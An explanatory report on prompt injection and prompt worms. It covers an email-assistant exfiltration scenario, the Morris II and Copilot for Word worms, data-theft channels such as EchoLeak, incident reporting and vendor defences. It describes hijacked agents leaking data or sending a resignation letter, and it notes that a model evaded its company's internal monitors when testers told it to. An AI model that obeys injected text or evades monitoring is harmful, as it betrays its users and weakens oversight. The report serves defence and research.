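# Is the AI industry prepared for prompt injection and self-propagating prompt attacks?

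## How prompt injection works and how an injected prompt can spread

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models produce text by continuing the text they receive. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, and the model follows them against the wishes of the software's user or operator. The attacker does not need a password or an error in the program code. A few sentences in a web page, job application, shared document or email can be enough.

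The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user. An agent is a language model that can call tools over several steps, for example to send email, run code or edit files, and it can use those tools to carry out the attacker's request. When one model's output becomes another's input, the injected instruction can spread to the second model.

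The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French, and it instead followed an instruction in the passage to output a joke. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed the name. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to write threats against the president.

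### Why instructions and data run together

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the model runs, the product joins all the model's input into one sequence of tokens, called the context. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) writes the simplest case as p = s || x, where s is the instruction, x is the data and || means joining end to end. An attacker who controls part of x can put a second instruction there. In the paper's example, a model summarises product reviews, one of which contains an instruction to call the product bad, and the summary does so.

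Databases had a similar problem. Many websites build commands in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can therefore change what the command does. The fix is the parameterised query, which passes the command and the entry to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. Willison at first hoped for the same separation in language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his original post that separating the two inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director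 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, whereas inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", which the model predicts from all the text so far.

Developers try to add the missing distinction by marking the source of each part of the context and training models to rank the parts. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), summarises several vendors' published rankings: the model developer's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the platform and the product, then the user's message, while web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Models learn to follow this ranking in training, but nothing in the underlying system enforces it, so a cleverly worded web page can still override the user.

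Better marking would not fully solve the problem, because whether an instruction is legitimate also depends on context. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that a line in a document asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address is only content if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out what the document says. Likewise, an emailed request for details of a stock-market listing may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. A filter that looks only at the sentence cannot tell these cases apart, because the answer depends on the user's task and the organisation's policy on who may ask for what.

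Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but they are not the same. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and the result may not break any safety rule. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker making a customer-support bot recommend a competitor.

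### An injection by email, step by step

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while doing something else, so the victim is a user who may have done nothing careless. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection as companies were beginning to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes.

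Suppose a company gives its purchasing manager an email assistant that can search her mailbox, draft replies and send them. An attacker emails her a plausible enquiry about an order and adds a passage asking the assistant to include the company's latest supplier prices in the reply. The attacker may leave the passage visible or format it so that the mail program doesn't display it but the assistant's model still receives it.

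The message arrives in her mailbox, where at first it is only stored text. Then the manager asks the assistant to deal with the morning's email, or the product starts processing each new message automatically. The software assembles the model's context from the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's request, a description of the available tools, the new message, and some older messages that look relevant. It finds the older messages through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the context. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) explains that any document in the mailbox may end up in the context unless something constrains the search. In this case, the supplier prices and the attacker's request for them are now in the same sequence of tokens.

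If the model treats the passage as one more part of the letter, to be answered or ignored, the attack fails. If it follows the passage, it writes a reply that includes the prices. To send the reply, the model outputs a short structured request to the mail tool, and ordinary program code executes that request with the manager's permissions. The mail server processes the result as a normal message from a legitimate account. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for this kind of failure, in which a program with high privileges acts on behalf of someone who has few. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model remains "inherently confusable".

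Some products show the manager a draft to edit, discard or approve, while others send the reply themselves once she has given a general direction. Reviewing the draft gives her a chance to notice the prices, but it is not complete protection. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* finds that a hostile sender can extract sensitive information from an inbox even when the user has the final say.

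An attack's success also depends partly on chance. A model usually samples its output from a range of likely continuations, so an email that fails today may work tomorrow. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's problem as a search for the text x most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's objective. In the records they compiled from two public attack competitions, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, but an attacker can send many emails.

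### From one injection to a prompt worm

The theft of the price list ends with the reply. For the injection to spread, the model must also copy the attacker's instruction into its output, and that output must become another model's input.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, gave the copying a formal definition. Let G be the model and let its input be w || x || y, where x is the attacker's instruction and w and y are the text around it. The instruction is self-replicating if

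G(w || x || y) → payload || x

so that the output holds both the harmful content (the payload) and the instruction x itself. An ordinary prompt makes a model produce data. A self-replicating prompt makes it produce another prompt, which can act on the next reader as it acted on the first.

Suppose the passage in the manager's email also makes the assistant copy the passage into its replies, one of which goes to a supplier. If the supplier's staff read their own mail, the spread stops there, because to them the passage is at most an odd paragraph. But if the supplier uses an assistant to read incoming mail, the passage enters that assistant's context, and the process can repeat with no further effort by the attacker. A self-replicating prompt that spreads from one assistant to another in this way is a prompt worm.

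Even when a model replicates an injected prompt, the prompt spreads only if the application around the model passes it on. Cohen and colleagues describe two ways an email application can do this. In the first, the infected message stays in the mailbox until a new email arrives on a related subject. The application then retrieves the old message as background for its reply, and the reply carries a copy of the prompt. This route is slow and depends on what the search retrieves. In the second, the application chooses its next action from the model's output, so the injected text can steer it directly into forwarding the message. This can happen immediately, but only in a product that lets model output decide where mail goes.

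In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant that could read email, look up contacts and send messages, using prepared content and no connection to real systems. A planted email made the assistant forward the injection to the user's contacts, and they wrote that "the prompt is a computer worm". They also showed that a model could save part of an injection to its long-term notes and come under its influence again when it read them in a later session. This kept the injection active within one assistant but would not spread it to others unless they shared notes.

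Injected prompts can also spread by means other than email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious instructions passed between agents in direct messages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an attack, demonstrated on coding assistants, that spread through git repositories, where programmers store and share code. Willison (2026) reported a self-spreading attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which a document made with an infected source became a new source of infection.

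The word "worm" can suggest more independence than these systems have. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the application must still index, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically. It also notes that Morris II, the test worm built by Cohen and colleagues, showed that such an attack was feasible but was not an outbreak on public email. Other prompt worms need people at every step. The Word attack spreads only when somebody uses an infected file in further work. It still counts as a prompt worm because the attacker does nothing more after planting the first document, but how fast it spreads depends on office habits. Whether it grows at all depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new carriers that each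 infected one produces.

### The other kind of "AI worm"

The term "AI worm" is used for two different kinds of attack. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* applied it to the Word attack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, apply it to malware that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses on new machines. "AI-driven worm" is a clearer name for the second kind. A traditional computer worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, and patching the flaws they exploit stops it. Guan and colleagues' program examines each target, works out an attack with a freely downloadable model, takes control of the machine and installs a copy of itself. If the machine has a suitable graphics processor, the program also installs the model there, so it runs on stolen computing power.

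The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them. The conditions favoured the worm: every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Even so, it took about five days to reach half the network.

That experiment did not use prompt injection. An AI-driven worm uses a model to decide how to attack, while a prompt worm gets the victim's own assistant to copy it and needs no break-in, because the assistant already has permission to read and write. Against AI-driven worms, Guan and colleagues recommend fast patching, dividing networks into segments and requiring fresh authorisation for each access. They add that safeguards at the company that made the model are irrelevant to a worm running its own copy, whereas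 against a prompt worm that company's training is one of the main obstacles. *The Promptware Kill Chain* also lists mixed cases, in which an injection made an agent run a program that installed conventional malware, after which the language model played no further part.

### Who can do something about it

Several parties are usually responsible for a product like the email assistant. The model developer trains the model, the vendor builds and sells the assistant, and the deployer is the organisation that gives it to staff. One company may fill all three roles. The deployer's security operations team, if there is one, watches for attacks.

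The model developer can train the model to give injected text less weight and can test it against known attacks, but it generally does not know which mailboxes and tools a given customer will connect. The vendor makes the initial decisions about what enters the context, how the software marks outside text, which tools the assistant has, whether sending requires a click, and what the product logs. David C places the most weight on the vendor's safeguards in ordinary program code, which restrict what the system can do whatever the model outputs.

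Deployers cannot retrain the model and usually cannot rewrite the product, but they can decide whose mail the assistant reads, which files it can search and whether it sends mail automatically. They are also responsible for the remaining risk, and David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate it to consider whether the task suits a language model at all. The setting that determines which mail is trusted deserves particular care because of prompt worms. Chang and colleagues describe systems that treat mail from outside as untrusted and mail from inside as trusted. After its first hop within a company, a prompt worm arrives from a colleague's real account, so a control that applies only to outside mail would let it through.

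Security teams need the vendor's logs to detect attacks. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. In public web patterns and signals from its Defender security products, Microsoft has already seen numerous attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories, using "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links carried hidden instructions. These attempts may not have changed any assistant's advice. The equivalent sign of a prompt worm would be the same unusual passage appearing in many mailboxes, which a team can search for only if someone has kept the records.

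Practitioners who accept all of this still disagree about how well prepared the industry is. Some think injection is a known weakness that companies can manage by layering several imperfect safeguards. Others expect that it will remain possible to deceive models, so they think safety has to come from limiting what an assistant can access and do. Many working engineers think ordinary security practice is enough, with a person approving important actions. Critics say the industry is unprepared and that organisations are giving agents access to their systems without planning for such attacks.

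## What vendors did when shown injection attacks

Researchers who find a vulnerability in a product usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. The vendor's response during that time is some evidence of how prepared it was. The companies involved have responded publicly to two prompt worms: Morris II, which ran on test software in 2024, and a worm that spread through Microsoft Word documents in 2026.

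### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi attacked email assistants they had written themselves, so no real mailbox was at risk. The assistants ran on Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0, and LLaVA, a freely available model that reads images as well as text. The hostile prompt was text in some tests and inside a picture in others. The researchers got the assistants to send spam, give away personal data, and pass the prompt on.

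In an updated version of the study, the researchers tested the worm among 2,000 ordinary emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the hostile message included a jailbreak meant to give it priority over the assistant's other instructions. The worm spread through retrieval, and the emails that carried it also contained sensitive items from the victim's context. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

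Wired asked the model developers about the exploit. OpenAI attributed it to unchecked user input and said it was making its systems more resilient. Google did not comment.

OpenAI was partly right, because the researchers had written the code that stored incoming mail and sent replies without human review, and any developer who builds on a model makes the same choices. But "user input" is an odd name for a stranger's email, which the user did not write and may not have read. The problem of context that Chang and colleagues describe also makes such email difficult to check. The promise of more resilient systems was too general to verify later. No customer was running the test assistants, so there was no product to patch and no deadline for a patch.

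### The Copilot for Word worm

Microsoft sells Copilot for Word, and its Security Response Center (MSRC) takes reports of flaws in the product. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, discovered the worm. According to CyberInsider, his earlier work had influenced one interaction with an assistant at a time, whereas this attack could spread itself from file to file.

The attack starts with a document containing instructions hidden from human readers. When someone asks Copilot to draft or edit a report using that document as a source, the software strips out the formatting and passes all the text to the model, which may treat the hidden instructions as part of the user's request. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a demonstration in which Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. The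 new file remained infectious even if the original document no longer existed. The user does not have to attach the infected file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material.

Smith points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that Måløy did not show that receiving, opening or forwarding an infected document does anything. The text does nothing until an AI system processes it. The worm installs no malware, and Måløy's report contains no evidence that anyone has used it against a real organisation.

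Måløy reported the worm to the MSRC on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. On 3 April Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature, called Edit with Copilot, and his original prompt stopped working. By 9 April he had reworded it to work again. The MSRC opened a second case a day after he reported the new prompt. The second fix took until 14 July, when Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had reproduced the whole chain with GPT-5.6, the newest model then available. He reproduced it again on 28 July and published his account that day as *Context Collapse, Part 3: AI Worming Through Word*.

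He had waited 144 days before publishing, rather than the customary 90, and he praised the MSRC's cooperation. He reasoned that organisations could take precautions if they knew of the risk and would be just as exposed if he stayed silent. He did withhold the exact wording of his prompt.

### How a flaw can be both addressed and open

Microsoft told The Register that it had addressed the findings, but Måløy maintains that the class of attack remains open. Both can be right if "the findings" means the specific attacks he reported. A report to a vendor contains a particular document, a particular wording and the steps to reproduce the attack. Microsoft's engineers can repeat those steps after a change and reasonably mark the report as resolved if Copilot now ignores the hidden text. Smith's account fits this reading, because it says that Microsoft's mitigations blocked the original prompts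 but modified ones could still reproduce the behaviour when Måløy published.

With most software flaws, blocking the reported attack also blocks nearly every attack of the same kind. If a program crashes when somebody enters a very long name, the developer adds a length check that stops every long name. Nobody has an equivalent check for hostile instructions, because the same request can take any number of forms, and a model that disregards one may follow another. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports two mitigations over the 144 days, one of which was the model upgrade. A newer model may well follow fewer hostile instructions, but nobody can tell from the upgrade which ones it will still follow.

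It is unclear whether the fixes made the attack harder. Måløy got past the first fix within six days and the second in about one day, which gives no sign that the attack was getting harder. But he had four months' practice by July, and the dates do not show how many versions he tried or how often the successful ones worked. An attacker without his experience might have given up in April.

According to Måløy, the fixes failed because a model has to read untrusted content to judge whether it is safe, and by then the content has already influenced the output. Putting a separate detector in front of the model only moves the problem, he argues, because a detector that could recognise an attack this sophisticated would have to be roughly as capable as the model it protects. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) reports that no comparable product has a complete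 mitigation and that such attacks may never be fixed. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) was not surprised by the outcome either. He knew of hidden white text from job applications, but this was the first example he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

The argument about detection is strong, but vendors have options other than detection. Word controls the formatting, so ordinary program code could find text that is invisible on the page and warn the user that a source contains it. Code could also force everything Copilot writes into a visible colour. Neither measure would stop the model from obeying a visible instruction, such as one in the middle of a long appendix. But they would make the worm's copies easier for the next reader to notice, which would make it harder for the worm to spread through an office.

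For now, customers have to do much of the work of protecting themselves. Måløy advises them to treat every outside document as untrusted, check source documents before giving them to Copilot, and review whatever it produces. Malwarebytes also explains how to turn Copilot off. Checking source documents can be difficult because Word's Document Inspector misses some methods of hiding text, including the one used in the demonstration. Smith recommends examining a copy of the file as plain text and comparing names, dates and totals in the output with the source, since well-written output can still contain altered figures.

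If somebody has already used a suspicious file, deleting the one strange line would leave the false figures in place. The organisation also has to stop sharing every document that Copilot made from the file, find out who used which sources and when, and restore earlier versions.

### Attacks that need a way out

Måløy sent Microsoft two other Copilot reports that year, and both led to more definite fixes. In the first, a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" function save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the victim's sessions until someone deleted it. According to iTnews, Microsoft fixed this for every customer, and customers didn't have to do anything. In the second, hidden instructions in external email could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into replies to the attacker, or treat the organisation as under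 cyberattack.

The Outlook flaw is listed as CVE-2026-55145 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws. The fix protects only customers who enable the external-sender flag in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. The flag does not stop a prompt worm that is already spreading inside a customer's organisation.

Other reports on Copilot concern data theft, where the defender has an advantage because the data has to get out. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red about the Copilot flaw CVE-2026-24299, uses Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default, since it reads its users' email, chats and shared documents, so the obvious place to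 intervene is the outside channel. According to the post, many vendors have had to patch this kind of leak.

Three published attacks on Copilot used different channels. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes one that began with an email, and BeyondMachines reports one by the researcher Adam Logue that began with an Office document. The security company Varonis disclosed the third, SearchLeak, in June 2026, and trackr.live covers it in *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*. The last row shows the Word worm for comparison.

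| Attack | How the instructions got in | How the harm got out |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | An email that Copilot retrieved as background | A link or image address carrying the data |
| Diagram attack | A document that the user asked Copilot to summarise | A diagram that Copilot drew |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | A specially made link to Copilot Search | The address of an image, which the user's software then loaded |
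| Copilot for Word worm | A document that Copilot used as a source | The document that the user had asked for |

Ordinary code can block the last step of each theft, whatever the model writes, by removing the link, refusing to load an image from an unknown address, or drawing the diagram without live content. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, but the data stays where it is. Microsoft cannot block the Word worm this way, because the harm is carried by the finished document, which the product exists to produce.

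Blocking one way of sending data out does not block the others, however. When EchoLeak appeared, Microsoft already had a filter for injected prompts, a function that removed links from Copilot's output, and a list of approved domains to which the page could connect. The attack evaded the filter, wrote its link in a format that the removal function missed, and sent the data through a Microsoft domain on the approved list. SearchLeak, the following year, used an image written directly in HTML, so these repairs were specific too. Still, a product has a limited number of ways to contact the outside world, and its engineers can list them, whereas nobody can list every possible wording of a prompt. trackr.live concludes that security teams should look for such theft in outgoing traffic, not in the prompt.

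Varonis had earlier reported another theft, Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307), in which the victim only had to click a link to Copilot. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sorts vulnerabilities like these by the part of the agent at fault. It attributes EchoLeak and ShareLeak, a flaw in Copilot Studio, to the agent's data, Reprompt to its context, and a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to its tools. This works well when there is one part to repair. The Word worm fits less easily because the harm came from the combination of Word, the file search and the model, each of which did roughly what its designers intended.

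### Reporting a real attack

Everyone who made these reports knew which document or link they had planted. A company that suffers a real attack starts with a wrong total in a report or an email that nobody remembers sending, and has to work out what its agent read, why it acted as it did, and whom to tell. Pustozerova and colleagues looked at how this process should work, with contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, including one from the MSRC. They found that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Earlier proposals cover either AI systems that are not agents or agent incidents that are not attacks.

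European law fills only part of the gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers must report when a system causes harm that the Act defines, such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. They don't have to report an attacker taking control of an agent by itself. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that flaws like EchoLeak and Reprompt fall outside the duty unless they lead to such harm.

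Suppose a prompt worm has spread from an infected document through forty reports in a company, but the halved figures have not yet misled anyone into a costly decision. That is the best time to warn the company's suppliers and customers, who may have received copies. On this reading, however, Article 73 would not require a report, even if the assistant counted as high-risk. A separate EU code of practice covers serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, but it applies to the developers of those models, not to the companies that use them.

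The paper's main proposal is a list of what an incident report about an agent should contain. One input and one output may be enough to explain what went wrong with a simple AI system, but an agent acts over many steps, so investigators need the whole sequence. For the purchasing manager's email assistant, the report would include its message history, the text it generated while reasoning, every document it retrieved and its source, and anything it wrote to its memory. It would also list the tools the assistant actually used, rather than all those available to it, and whose permissions it had at each step. If several agents work together, the report should include their messages to each other, since these can carry hostile instructions.

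The experts consider the context especially important because the hostile text may be in it only briefly and leave no trace afterwards. They want a full copy of it in a form that nobody can alter. They also distinguish the independence that designers gave an agent from the independence it had in practice. Investigators should know whether a person clicked "approve" before the email with the supplier prices went out, or whether the user had told the assistant to send everything by itself.

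The AI Act requires logs, and the organisations that hold them must keep them for at least six months. But it does not specify entries for tool calls, memory writes or tasks that one agent hands to another. Six months may also be too short for an attack prepared gradually. An infected Word file could easily sit unused in a shared folder for longer, and the record of where it came from might no longer exist by the time Copilot retrieved it.

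Pustozerova and colleagues describe several risks of more logging. Complete records of an agent's context contain personal data and business secrets. An attacker might stage an incident to force a competitor to disclose information in the report. A compromised agent could tamper with its own logs, and an attacker who knew what the reports cover could design an attack that falls outside them. If companies use agents to write or analyse the reports, those agents are also vulnerable to injection.

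A partial solution is to store detailed evidence privately and publish much less, preferably as broad categories instead of free text. The paper cites European aviation as an encouraging example that a duty to report need not discourage people from reporting. The law there combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and avoids punishing the people who report. The paper also warns that under the Biological Weapons Convention, worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

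The scheme is preliminary, and the paper does not test it on an actual incident. It leaves open which items should be compulsory, how long companies should keep them, and how to detect incidents automatically. It also acknowledges that confirmed attacks on working agents are still fairly few, since criminals mostly prefer phishing and stolen passwords, which are cheaper and more reliable. Another question it leaves open is how to tell whether a flaw or an incident generalises beyond the reported case. Microsoft and Måløy had no agreed way to settle that for the Word worm, and a customer told that a vendor has "addressed" an injection report has no standard way to find out either.

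## The view that injection is a known weakness to be managed in layers

The large vendors do not expect a repair to end a whole class of attack, the standard by which Microsoft's repairs to Copilot for Word look like failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI browser, compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Fortune (2025) reported a similar warning from Brave, a competing browser company, that all AI browsers are vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

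The vendors think useful products should not wait for a complete fix. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) argues that assistants are more helpful when they can reach the web and the user's apps. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these connections carry risks the industry has not fully addressed, and wants users to decide whether to take them. An email assistant that never read mail from strangers would be safe from their instructions, but it would be of little use to a purchasing manager.

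Companies made a similar choice about email. Spam and fraud never went away, but filters made them tolerable. Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Gemini. Each layer makes an attack harder, so attackers have to spend more or use methods that are easier to spot. A thief who values the manager's price list at $500 would spend an afternoon writing an email that works, but wouldn't bother if it took three weeks, even though the theft would still be possible.

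Hostile instructions are still rare on the web, but they are increasing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at just over 12,000 of them, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Layers that act on the text

The innermost layer is training a model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training in which each example is a short conversation. A higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. The model writes the next message, a small program checks whether it follows the rule, and the training rewards answers that do.

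OpenAI deliberately kept these tasks simple. A model might fail a task with a complicated rule because it misunderstood the rule, even if it had ranked the messages correctly. A second model acting as judge would make its own mistakes. OpenAI also had to make sure that a model could not score well just by refusing everything.

A version of GPT-5 Mini trained in this way did better on most of OpenAI's tests. On one set of attacks, its score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, which suggests a small loss of capability, although OpenAI reports none.

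The ranking helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from, so products mark outside text before the model receives it. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, recommends putting outside text between special tags and telling the model to ignore any commands there. The app also has to neutralise any copies of those tags in the outside text. Otherwise an attacker could write a closing tag in the middle of an email, and everything after it would seem to come from the app.

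Microsoft's Spotlighting is a set of stronger marking techniques. One inserts an unusual character between the words of an untrusted passage, so the mark runs throughout and an attacker can't escape it by forging a closing tag. Another encodes the passage so that it no longer looks like ordinary sentences. The product's standing instructions explain the marking to the model and tell it not to obey marked text. Google uses a similar approach for Gemini, surrounding the content with reminders to keep to the user's task. In all these cases the model still has to read the passage to do its work, so a persuasive passage can influence it.

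Classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into hostile and harmless, are meant to remove hostile text before that happens. Google trains its classifiers on attacks found by outside researchers and its own staff. When the manager asks Gemini to summarise her mail, it leaves out any message the classifier flags. According to Google's guidance for administrators, she sees a notice that some content was excluded for security reasons. If every message she asked about is suspicious, she gets a security warning instead.

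OpenAI has less confidence in this layer. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters of this kind usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed. The post reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of routine tasks. The email also claims that the recipient's assistant has authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

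### Layers that limit what the assistant can do

OpenAI concludes from such cases that a product should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Its engineers look for a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the model, such as an email from a stranger. They also look for a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending information to a third party. Ordinary program code can restrict these actions without judging whether the email is malicious.

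The Copilot thefts that used links and images show why vendors' first defenses targeted web addresses. When software loads an address, the site's owner receives the whole address, including any private data the model has written into it. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. It also does not display images from outside addresses, which Google says makes EchoLeak's image method inapplicable to Gemini.

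OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of approved sites is insufficient because many reputable sites can redirect visitors, so a link may start on an approved site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public addresses, and the agent may automatically load only addresses in that index. An address that the model has composed from the manager's price list will not be there, so the agent has to find another page or the user gets a warning. This protects against data leaking through the address itself, but it does not make the page's contents trustworthy.

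Vendors have to consider every channel an attack could use, and some are easy to miss. Fortune (2025) reported a demonstration on the Atlas browser in which a hidden action behind a web page's button copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard, where it had no effect until the user pasted it.

Restricted modes close many channels at once. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode, in-depth research and file downloads, and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. Atlas has milder restrictions. Fortune describes one mode in which the agent works without the user's logins and another that helps users watch the agent while it operates on sensitive sites.

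OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's limits. Injections can still enter through an uploaded file or a stored web page and make an answer wrong. Memory and shared conversations keep working, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant. In managed workplaces, administrators choose which connected apps stay on, so a badly chosen app could reopen a channel that the setting had closed.

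For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features. *Elevated Risk labels* states that injection is the most common reason for the label, and that OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties. Customers who turn them on therefore also accept part of the risk by contract.

The outermost layer is monitoring after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, says that OpenAI uses tools to monitor all outside use of Astra for behaviour that goes against what users or the company intended. The monitoring covers model misbehaviour in general, but it might also detect an agent that an injection has hijacked. This layer can also fail, since OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

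Monitoring can find real injection attempts. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts in the "Summarize with AI" links in email traffic. They traced the prompts to 31 companies and published searches that customers can run on their own email and chat messages.

### How a found attack becomes a defence

Every layer that judges text needs examples of attacks. Human red teams, which attack their own company's product to find weaknesses, cannot write enough examples to train a model, so OpenAI trains models to write them. One early obstacle was scoring the attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an injection can aim at anything the user did not want, so no single test can show whether it succeeded. The paper's method generates the scoring rules automatically.

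OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas's browser agent and learn from its successes and failures. The model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The model then revises the injection and can repeat the process several times. Seeing the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot. In one attack it found, an email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the letter.

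OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that still work and releases the new version. It released one such version to all Atlas users in December 2025, after its attacker found a new class of injections. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. If they see outsiders using a new technique, they can imitate it and run it through the same process.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that trains alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and finish their task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In a replica of an earlier red-teaming contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to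 order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and does not release GPT-Red itself.

Google starts with a catalogue of attacks drawn from human and automated red teams, public reports and outside researchers, whom it rewards. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and assign it to a team. Software called Simula then generates variants. Google retrains its classifiers on some of these and tests the classifiers on others. Engineers also use this material to improve the instructions for other defences and to train Gemini. SecurityWeek describes this cycle for Gemini 2.5, where Google used automated attacks targeting sensitive information as training examples.

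Retraining takes time, so Google also has a central policy engine in which engineers can change rules quickly, for example to remove any text that matches a known pattern. Google tests whether a defence helps by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence turned on and then off.

The companies differ in how much of this an outsider can check.

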